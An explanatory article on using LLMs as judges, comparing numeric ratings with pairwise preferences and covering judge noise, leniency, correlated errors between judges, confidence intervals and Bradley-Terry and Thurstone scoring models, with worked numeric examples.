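# Numeric ratings and binary preferences from LLM judges: what each can and cannot recover

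## What does an LLM judge report, and what are we trying to learn from it?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that people prompt to evaluate text, most often responses from other language models. Developers use judges to assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether a chatbot had good reason to refuse a request. A judge can give a single response a numeric rating, such as 7 out of 10, or it can express a preference by choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. People often convert one format into the other, but ratings and preferences contain different information and are prone to different errors.

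*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using an LLM as a judge and was the first systematic study of it. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts on answers to 80 open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so LLM judges were an attractive substitute. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) calls LLM judging the de facto standard for subjective evaluation at scale. Developers now use judges to rank models on leaderboards, to supply the reward signal in training, and to pick the best of several draft answers to show a user.

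### A small example

Suppose two judges read three responses, A, B and C, to one request: explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Each judge first rates every response separately from 1 to 10. Judge 1 gives A, B and C the ratings 9, 8 and 8. Judge 2 gives them 7, 6 and 3. Then each judge sees the responses two at a time and names the better one or declares a tie. (The numbers are invented.)

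| Judge | Pair | Ratings | Margin | Derived preference | Direct preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 9, 8 | 1 | A | tie |
| 1 | A and C | 9, 8 | 1 | A | A |
| 1 | B and C | 8, 8 | 0 | tie | B |
| 2 | A and B | 7, 6 | 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A and C | 7, 3 | 4 | A | A |
| 2 | B and C | 6, 3 | 3 | B | B |

The margin is the difference between two ratings, and the derived preference is the sign of that difference. The direct preference is the judge's answer to a separate question, asked with both responses in view. It differs from the derived preference in three of the six rows.

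### How a judge produces each output

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

A written rating is the simplest output. To get one, Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge for a short explanation and then a number from 1 to 10, written in a fixed format so that a program can extract it.

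The probabilities behind that number give more detail. Suppose Judge 1's probabilities for ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are 10%, 60% and 30% for B, and 40%, 50% and 10% for C. The most probable rating is 8 for both, which is why they tie in the table, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.2 and 7.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often such ties occur on a standard set of response pairs. On a 9-point scale and without written reasoning, the most probable rating was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Written reasoning also narrowed the distribution. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's rating fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when the model explained itself first, so the average then adds little to the most probable rating.

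A judge can also produce a continuous rating without any number tokens. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked judges whether a response was good and took the probability of "yes" as the rating. Most of the values were near 0 or 1.

For a verdict, the prompt shows the judge two responses and asks for a letter, which can be A, B, or a third option for a tie. The options vary, and *Language Model Council* (2024) tried four versions, with and without a tie option and with and without a grade for "much better". Without a tie option, a judge has to pick a winner even when the two responses are identical.

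The order in which answers are shown can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), consistency across orders rose from 83% to 91% when a small model, Qwen 3 4B, reasoned first. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues record contradictory verdicts as a tie, so a tie in such data can mean either that the judge found the answers equal or that it contradicted itself.

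A soft preference replaces the verdict with a probability between 0 and 1 that one response is better. We can read it from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", have the judge write it as text, or estimate it by repeating the question, and the three methods can give different figures. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used repetition. Its judge answered four versions of the prompt four times each, so if 12 of the 16 answers favor A, the soft preference is 0.75. A value near one half can reflect ambiguity in the pair rather than a defect in the judge. In that study, the pairs that left the judge uncertain were also ambiguous for human readers.

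### What the outputs are supposed to measure

Statistical work on judges assumes that each response has a latent quality, a number that nobody observes directly but that the judge's output depends on. Someone still has to decide which property this number represents. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) borrow the term "construct" from psychological testing for the property an evaluation is meant to measure, and they insist on defining it before anyone collects ratings. Ranking the same three responses by helpfulness may well give a different order than ranking them by accuracy.

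Judge noise is the part of a judgment that varies for reasons unrelated to latent quality. Girrbach and colleagues measured one component of it by having 12 judges rate the same responses ten times at a moderate temperature. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating in 70 to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50%. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but not the rest of the noise, because a judge that always repeats its judgments can still depend on the order of the responses or the wording of the instruction.

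Leniency is a judge's tendency to rate everything higher or lower by a constant amount. Judge 1's ratings average 8.3 and Judge 2's average 5.3, and leniency may explain part of the difference. Human raters differ in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 5-point scale. A constant shift cancels out of a margin because both ratings contain it.

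Discrimination is how strongly the output changes when latent quality changes. Judge 2's ratings of the three responses span four points, and Judge 1's span one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, estimated something close to this for GPT-5 by comparing its ratings with reference labels, which are judgments the experimenter trusts. Among responses to the same prompt, a 10-point difference in the labels (out of 100) went with a difference of about 1.8 points in the ratings. Noise in the labels would also reduce the 1.8-point figure, so the judge may be more sensitive than it suggests.

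### Ordinal and interval scales

What a rating can be used for depends on what its numbers mean. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales, which most fields use. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so an 8 is better than a 7 but not by any defined amount. On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives temperature in Celsius as an example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

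The distinction between ordinal and interval scales matters when we average ratings. If system X receives ratings of 3 and 3 on a 5-point scale and system Y receives 1 and 4, X has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the scale is ordinal, we can relabel its top two steps, 4 and 5, as 6 and 7, because the order stays the same. Y then has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. An interval scale doesn't allow this relabeling, because it changes the distances between steps.

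Researchers have argued for nearly a century over whether ratings are interval data, mostly in the context of questionnaires, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). Katoch and colleagues side with the critics of treating them that way. They hold that averaging ordinal ratings can reverse an estimated effect and that more data will not fix this. Some evidence on LLMs also supports this view. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech, then compared a measurement scale built from the models' answers with one built from human answers. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but the distances between questions differed. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the models' scale.

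The Gaussian rating model treats a rating as a linear function of latent quality plus normally distributed noise, so it assumes that equal differences in ratings represent equal differences in quality. A binary preference avoids this assumption because it records only which of two responses the judge ranks higher.

### Four targets

People who run an LLM judge usually want to learn how the responses rank, how far apart they are in quality, how good each one is in absolute terms, or how often one system beats another.

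To choose the best of several answers to one prompt, we only need to know their order. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge rates all four equally, the choice is random and yields an average quality of about 0.74, however sensible the judge's ratings look across the whole dataset. In his test on 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, the correlation between ratings and reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-rated answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

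The size of the quality gap between two answers matters when the better one costs more. A company that routes each question to a cheap or an expensive model needs to know whether the expensive answer is better by enough to justify the extra cost. The size of the gap also matters in training, because what the model learns depends on the differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt.

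Deciding whether a response passes a safety threshold requires knowing its absolute level, because the best of four dangerous answers is still dangerous. As Katoch and colleagues point out, a comparison cannot express that both responses are bad. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes rubric-based grading and feedback to students among the tasks that need the absolute level. In these tasks, a judge's leniency directly distorts the result. With a pass mark of 7, Judge 1 passes all three responses in the example and Judge 2 passes only A. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a pass mark let through more responses when applied to the judge's scores than when applied to trusted labels.

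The win rate is the share of comparisons that one system wins against another, with ties counted as half a win. Leaderboards often use it to rank models, but ranking by average rating can give a different order. Suppose system X gets 7, 7, 7 and 2 on four prompts where system Y gets 6, 6, 6 and 9. X wins 75% of the comparisons, but it averages 5.75 and Y averages 6.75. Anyone ranking models has to decide whether one large loss should outweigh three narrow wins.

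### Direct and derived preferences

Let r(A) be the rating a judge gives when its prompt contains response A alone. The derived preference between A and B is the sign of r(A) − r(B). The direct preference is the judge's choice when its prompt contains both. The two preferences need not match, because they come from different questions. In a hybrid format, the judge sees both responses and rates each one. Comparing those ratings does not give a derived preference in this sense, because the judge did not see each response alone.

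Direct preferences can run in a circle, but derived preferences can't, because if r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) is above r(C). In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found a contradiction in the direct preferences, either a circle or an inconsistent pattern of ties, in 7% of sets of four responses for Llama-3.1-70B and 32% for the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Derived preferences tie far more often than direct ones. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers on a scale from 0 to 100 in Landesberg's main test, and its derived preferences tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, compared with 3.9% for its direct preferences. On the 5-point scale of *PersEvalBench* (2026), separate ratings tied in 35.9% of pairs.

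Published rates of disagreement between the two kinds of preference vary widely, in good part because studies treat ties differently. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, counted every mismatch, including a tie on one side only, and found disagreement in 59.4% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 58% for human annotators. The *TrustJudge* study also counted mismatched ties and found rates between 23% and 37% for four judges. For GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues report 70% agreement with ties included and 97% without. Their vote counts imply that only about 20 of the roughly 340 disagreements were reversals, where the ratings favored one response and the direct verdict favored the other.

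The dispute is mainly about how to interpret a pair that ties on ratings but gets a winner in a direct comparison. The judge may detect a difference too small for the rating scale to show, or it may pick a winner just because it was asked to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues for the second reading. Its two judges rated the responses in a pair only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when asked to compare them, and on many of the closest pairs the winner changed from one run to the next. Such instability is a reason to doubt a verdict, but a stable verdict could still reflect a consistent bias, which only reference labels can rule out.

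You can't tell from the form of a published score which question the judge answered. The system described in *From Weights to Words* (2026) can ask the judge to rate each option with a whole number from 0 to 5. It can also collect about 30 direct comparisons per option, discard those whose result changes with the order of the options, and convert the wins and losses into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method. Both methods produce one number per option, and the next stage of the system accepts either.

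## What does the Gaussian model of ratings assume, and what estimate follows from it?

When several judges rate the same response, we need to combine their ratings into one estimate of its quality. Most people take the average. The Gaussian rating model is a set of assumptions from which we can derive the best way to combine the ratings, which in the simplest case is the plain average.

The model describes the rating that judge j gives to response i as

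rating = leniency + discrimination × latent quality + noise, or rᵢⱼ = bⱼ + aⱼqᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The noise eᵢⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σⱼ that can differ between judges. If a judge has a leniency of 1, a discrimination of 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 1, its ratings of a response of quality 6 center on 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, and about two thirds of them fall between 4.8 and 6.8.

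### What each assumption buys

Linearity means that a given rise in quality raises the expected rating by the same amount everywhere on the scale. A judge's expected rating is then a times the quality plus b, so subtracting b from a rating and dividing by a gives an unbiased estimate of quality. The assumption must fail near the ends of the scale, because a judge that already averages 9.8 out of 10 can give a better response only a slightly higher average rating.

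The model also requires an interval scale. *AGORA* (2026) drops this requirement by using a graded-response model, in which each judge has thresholds along the quality line and the rating depends on where the response falls among them. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced and can differ between judges, so the same rating from a lenient judge and a severe one can stand for different levels of quality. On a five-step scale, the graded-response model needs five parameters per judge (four thresholds and a discrimination), while the Gaussian model needs three (a, b and σ).

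Constant variance means that a judge is equally noisy on every response, so each judge needs only one σ, which we can estimate by pooling all of the judge's repeated ratings. The noise can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges rated responses to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance came from differences between repeated ratings. The study attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but that share also includes any error a judge repeats every time.

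Judges are independent if knowing one judge's error on a response does not help predict another's. Averaging their ratings then tends to cancel the errors, and with J equally noisy judges it divides the noise variance by J.

We need to know the shape of the noise to calculate exact probabilities for single ratings, and the model assumes it is normal. For example, if a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and two responses differ by one point in expected rating, the margin between their ratings has a standard deviation of √2, and the judge rates the better response higher 76% of the time.

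### From the assumptions to a weighted average

Suppose we know each judge's leniency and discrimination. The corrected rating x = (r − b)/a equals the true quality plus noise with standard deviation s = σ/a. Under normal noise, the probability density of x when the true quality is q is proportional to exp(−(x − q)²/2s²). For independent judges these densities multiply, so the most likely q is the one that minimizes the sum of (x − q)²/s² over the judges. Setting the derivative to zero gives

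estimate = Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with weights wⱼ = 1/sⱼ²

Each judge's weight is the inverse of its noise variance, and the variance of the estimate is 1/Σwⱼ. If all judges are equally noisy, the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain mean.

Suppose two judges' corrected ratings of a response are 7 and 4, with noise standard deviations of 1 and 2. The weights are 1 and 1/4, so the estimate is (7 + 1)/1.25 = 6.4, with a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The plain mean is 5.5, with a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first judge alone.

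The gain depends on having the right variances. Swapping the two judges' noise levels would give an estimate of 4.6 with a variance of 2.6, over twice that of the plain mean. The weights also need to use s rather than σ, because a judge that rates nearly everything 8 has very little noise and would dominate every estimate if the weights used σ alone. Dividing σ by the discrimination a guards against this, since a judge whose ratings barely respond to quality has a small a and so a large s.

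Weighting the judges does not correct for their leniency. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters and found that LLaMA-3-8B rated 23.0 points too high on average and Qwen2.5-7B 9.5 points too high. The plain average of the two would be about 16 points too high. Ratings alone don't show how lenient a panel is overall, so correcting for it requires reference labels.

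### Spending a fixed budget on several judges

A developer who pays for each rating also has to decide which judge should rate which response, and how often. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a fixed budget in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*. In their setting, J judges can rate K responses on a bounded scale, and each judge has a known price per rating. They relax the constant-variance assumption by letting the unknown noise variance differ for every combination of judge and response. They still make the strong assumptions that every judge's ratings average out to the true quality and that all ratings are independent.

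The optimal plan needs only one judge per response, the one with the lowest product of price and variance. If a judge charges c dollars per rating and has variance σ², a dollar buys 1/c ratings. Each rating adds 1/σ² to the precision of the estimate, so the dollar adds 1/(cσ²). For example, if one judge costs 1 cent per rating and has a variance of 4, and another costs 3 cents and has a variance of 1, the products are 4 and 3, so the optimal plan spends all the money for that response on the more expensive judge.

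The plan also divides the budget between responses. To minimize the total squared error, each response should get a share proportional to the square root of its lowest price-variance product. To minimize the largest single error, the share should be proportional to the product itself.

This result does not support using a panel of judges. Under these assumptions, a second judge is worth paying for only if it offers exactly the same value for money as the first. The usual argument for a panel is that different judges have different biases, but this model assumes that judges have no bias.

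The variances aren't known in advance, so Lee and colleagues work in two phases. First, every judge rates every response a fixed number of times, and the spread of those ratings gives an estimate of each σ. The researchers then allocate the rest of the budget according to the optimal plan computed from these estimates, and use only the new ratings in the final weighted mean. A judge might give the same rating several times by chance and seem to have no noise, so the method adds a safety margin to every estimated standard deviation.

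For large budgets, the leading term of the method's error matches that of a planner who knew all the variances, and it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the budget. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this error by more than a logarithmic factor.

An appendix assumes that ratings are normally distributed instead of bounded. The method then no longer needs the safety margin, because the sample variance of normal data has a predictable percentage error even when the true variance is tiny. The number of first-phase ratings no longer depends on the budget, but it is still high. With 1,000 responses, ten judges and a tolerated failure probability of 5%, Lee and colleagues' formula gives 219 ratings from each judge on each response.

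In simulations with 1,000 responses and ten judges, the two-phase method had lower error than an even split of the budget, and its error approached that of the planner with known variances. But even the smallest budget in those simulations was enough for roughly 10,000 ratings per response.

A second experiment used stored ratings that Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and a Qwen model gave to responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The two-phase method again did better than an even split. The version designed for normal noise did at least as well as the version designed for bounded ratings, even though the real ratings were bounded.

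The HelpSteer2 experiment provides little evidence about quality as people see it. Lee and colleagues kept only the responses on which all three judges had the same most frequent rating, and they took that rating as the truth. Even then, the error leveled off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the judges' average ratings differed from that shared rating.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if every judge has a lasting bias, no budget is enough to recover the true quality without further information. They also note that at temperature zero, repeated ratings can be nearly identical and so provide little information about the variance. A judge that reliably repeats a wrong rating would then look like the best value for money.

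### Errors that judges share

Suppose J judges each have noise variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by J²:

variance of the mean = σ²(1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ)

As J grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. With ρ = 0.4, five judges reduce the variance to 0.52σ², compared with 0.2σ² if their errors were independent. Ten judges reduce it to 0.46σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.4σ². The effective number of independent judges, meaning the number that would give the same variance, is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.4, it is 1.9 for five judges and approaches 2.5 as J grows.

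Correlations of this size do occur, though most measurements come from right-or-wrong judgments rather than ratings. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between two sentences, and used the majority label of 100 human annotators as the reference. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A larger panel with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

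*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated LLM judges' errors are when they choose the better of two responses. A panel of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4.

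A high correlation between judges' errors does less harm when the judges make few errors, because the floor, ρσ², depends on σ² as well as ρ. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the five open-weight models with a pairwise prompt.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) measured the loss directly from the gap between judges and human annotators on language-inference questions. Averaging all 32 judges left between 33% and 45% of the error variance of a typical single judge. With independent errors, it would have left about 3%.

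There is less evidence for numeric ratings, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings followed the average human rating about as well as the mean rating of two randomly chosen people did. Averaging over more people improved the match substantially, while averaging over several LLM judges improved it only modestly.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two small models' ratings also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the average human rating (0.28 and 0.34). If errors were independent, the correlation between any two raters would be the product of their correlations with latent quality. Independent errors would produce these three correlations only if the average human rating correlated with quality at about 0.42. It seems more likely that the two models shared errors.

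*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) attributes shared errors to common influences on the judges, such as the length or style of a response. One version of the method models ratings, quality and these influences as jointly normal, and by default treats the strongest factor shared by the judges as quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will treat length as quality.

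Unequal weights can help when some judges' errors are more correlated than others'. If the error variances and covariances are known, the best weights come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, and they generally give less influence to noisy judges and to judges that nearly duplicate others. *JudgeMoE* (2026) estimated such weights from validation data, and they performed best among its baselines that used the same weights for every response.

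But if all judges are equally noisy and equally correlated, the best weights are equal, and the variance of the weighted average still cannot fall below ρσ². Kohli found that even with access to the correct answers, established aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved.

### Normal ratings and normal averages

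People often confuse the claim that a single rating equals its expected value plus normal noise with the claim that an average of ratings over many prompts is approximately normal. The second claim can be true even when the first is false.

The second claim rests on the central limit theorem. The mean of a large sample of independent draws from one distribution is approximately normal, whatever the distribution's shape, as long as its variance is finite (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Ratings on a fixed scale always have finite variance.

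Suppose a judge gives only 1s and 5s, in equal numbers. These ratings are far from normally distributed and have a standard deviation of 2. Their average over 400 independent prompts is still close to normally distributed, with a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the average.

| Result | Must single ratings be normal? | Other requirements |
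|---|---|---|
| A corrected rating is an unbiased estimate of quality | No | Linearity, known leniency and discrimination |
| Inverse-variance weights give the least variable unbiased weighted mean | No | Known variances, uncorrelated errors |
| No other unbiased estimate of any kind is less variable | Yes | Known variances, independent errors |
| Averaging cannot reduce the variance below ρσ² | No | Equal variances and correlations |
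| The better of two responses gets the higher rating with a calculable probability | Yes | Known noise variance and quality gap |
| A normal error bar is accurate for an average over prompts | No | Enough independent prompts |

The number of prompts needed depends on how the scores are distributed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with right-or-wrong scores and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

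Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated samples of 15 to 100 prompts to test the t-interval, which is slightly wider than the normal interval for small samples. For ratings from 1 to 5, the 95% interval contained the true mean 94.5% of the time with 15 prompts and 95.0% with 100. For binary scores, the figures were 72.2% and 91.4%.

The binary intervals fail mostly when one outcome is rare. A sample of 15 may then contain no example of it, so the estimated variance is zero. A win rate is an average of binary verdicts (apart from ties), so normal error bars are least reliable when the sample is small and one system nearly always wins.

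The good result for 1-to-5 ratings is limited evidence, because Arawjo generated those ratings by rounding numbers drawn from normal distributions or mixtures of them, and had no real 1-to-5 data to test. A judge that gives almost every response a 5 has the same problem as a binary score with a rare outcome. In the simulations of continuous scores, which included distributions concentrated at one end, coverage fell as low as 37.6%.

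For small samples, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for binary scores and a t-interval on a transformed scale for the average of numeric scores. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 prompts.

Ratings by several judges on the same prompts aren't independent draws either. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses was statistically significant in 79% of resampled panels from one part of their data, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The equivalent precaution for ratings is to average over the judges within each prompt before computing the standard error across prompts.

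Even an accurate interval describes only the average rating that this judge would give over more prompts of the same kind. More prompts don't remove the judge's leniency, so its average can have a narrow error bar and still lie far from another judge's. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in leniency between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores on MT-Bench at the default setting.

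## How are binary preferences turned into numeric scores?

The simplest way to score responses from binary preferences is to count how often each one wins. This works when every pair is compared equally often, but 100 responses make 4,950 pairs, and comparing them all takes a lot of compute. When the judge sees only some of the pairs, a response can win often just because it was compared with weak ones. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models correct for this. They give each response a latent score, assume that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores, and estimate all the scores together.

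### Two models of a comparison

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his model in 1927. It assumes that a judge perceives the quality of each response with a normally distributed error and prefers the response that seems better. In the simplest version, Case V, the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ for every response. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

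P(A beats B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / σ√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a judge's separate ratings followed the Gaussian rating model with constant noise, its derived preferences would follow the Thurstone model exactly. For direct preferences the perceived qualities are only a hypothesis, because the judge never reports them.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and it drew much more study after Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve:

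P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The gap s(A) − s(B) is therefore the log-odds that A wins. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the two models as members of one family, in which the probability that A wins is an increasing function of the gap divided by the noise level.

Suppose A wins 7 of 10 comparisons with B. The Bradley-Terry gap between their scores is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The Thurstone gap is 0.52 noise units, since Φ(0.52) ≈ 0.7. One noise unit is σ√2. If B also wins 7 of 10 against C, the gap between A and C is twice as large, and both models predict that A would beat C about 85% of the time, even if the judge has never compared them.

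| Result for A against B and for B against C | Model | Gap per step | Predicted wins of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wins in 10 | Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 84.5% |
| 7 wins in 10 | Thurstone | 0.52 | 85.3% |
| 9 wins in 10 | Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 9 wins in 10 | Thurstone | 1.28 | 99.5% |

The models differ noticeably only for lopsided pairs, where telling a 98.8% win probability from 99.5% would take hundreds of comparisons. In practice, people choose between the models mostly for convenience.

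### Fitting the scores

To fit either model, we look for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product, over all comparisons, of the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. If response i beat response j wᵢⱼ times, its logarithm is

log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

For a single pair with 7 wins and 3 losses this is 7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.7. With more responses there is generally no formula for the best scores, so a program approaches them step by step. Zermelo's algorithm for the Bradley-Terry model works with strengths πᵢ = e^sᵢ, so that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ):

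1. Give every response a strength of 1.
2. Replace each response's strength with its number of wins divided by Σ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where nᵢⱼ is the number of times it met response j.
3. Repeat step 2 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms.

In the example, the ratio of A's strength to B's starts at 1, rises to 1.4, 1.75 and 1.98 in the first three rounds, and eventually approaches 7/3. Hunter (2004), in *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models*, gave simple conditions under which algorithms of this type reach the single best fit. These algorithms can be slow, and Newman proposed a variant that usually needs far fewer rounds. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026), it is still unclear whether the variant is always preferable. The Thurstone likelihood also has a single peak, which general-purpose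 optimization software can find.

In the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If the judge has compared all pairs equally often, a higher score means more expected wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as counting their wins. The model also estimates how far apart the responses are and predicts the outcomes of comparisons.

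### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. The zero point is therefore a convention, and most software either makes the scores average zero or sets one of them to zero.

The unit is also a convention. A gap of 0.52 noise units could come from a small quality difference and a precise judge or from a large difference and a noisy judge, and the verdicts would look the same. Leaderboards often convert Bradley-Terry scores to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding 1500. The gap of 0.85 then becomes 147 points, with the same meaning.

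Some sets of comparisons leave more than the zero point and the unit undetermined. If a judge compares A with B and C with D but never compares across the pairs, we can add any number to both C's and D's scores without changing the likelihood. To put all responses on one scale, the comparisons must form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two responses. A single long chain is enough in principle, but it gives poor estimates of the gaps between distant responses. If a judge compares ten responses only with their neighbors in a line, the gap between the first and the last is the sum of nine estimated gaps, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Shah and colleagues prove that the achievable error depends on how well connected the graph is.

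A connected comparison graph does not guarantee finite scores. If A wins all 10 comparisons with B, the likelihood is p¹⁰, where p is the probability that A beats B. The likelihood keeps rising as p approaches 1, and p reaches 1 only when the gap between their scores is infinite. Finite estimates exist only if, however we split the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

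The usual remedy is to add a fraction of a win to each side. Adding half a win makes the result 10.5 to 0.5 and the gap ln 21 = 3.0. Adding a tenth of a win makes the gap ln 101 = 4.6. We can tell from the data that the gap is large, but its reported size depends heavily on the fraction we chose.

### Cycles

If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no three scores can reproduce all three results. Suppose each win is by 7 to 3. Every response then has 10 wins in 20 comparisons, so both models give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. A judge that flipped a coin each time would produce the same scores, although the actual judge's preferences are far from random. We can detect the problem only by comparing the predicted and observed win shares for each pair. In larger sets of responses, the fitted scores are a compromise between the conflicting results.

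A cycle is weaker evidence of a contradiction when the judge has compared each pair only once, because noise also produces cycles. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Repeating the comparisons shows whether the cycle persists.

### Ties and soft preferences

The basic models have no place for a tie. One solution is to count it as half a win for each side. Another is an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, in which the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to

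A wins: π(A), B wins: π(B), tie: λ√(π(A)π(B))

The parameter λ is the judge's tendency to declare ties, which are most likely when the strengths are equal. If A has strength 7, B has strength 3, and λ = 1, A wins 48% of the time, B wins 21%, and 31% of comparisons end in a tie.

Counting ties as half wins can give a different score gap from Davidson's model. Suppose A has 4 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties against B. Counting ties as half wins makes the result 6 to 4, a gap of ln 1.5 = 0.41. Davidson's model accounts for the ties with a separate parameter, λ, and estimates the gap from the 4 wins and 2 losses, which gives ln 2 = 0.69.

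A soft preference counts as a fraction of a win. If the judge gives A a probability p of being better than B, the comparison adds p ln P(A beats B) + (1 − p) ln P(B beats A) to the log-likelihood. A single soft preference of 0.7 therefore implies the same score gap as 7 wins in 10. A single binary verdict implies an infinite gap, because it records which response won but not how strongly the judge preferred it. Using soft preferences this way works only if the judge's 0.7 corresponds to a 70% win share.

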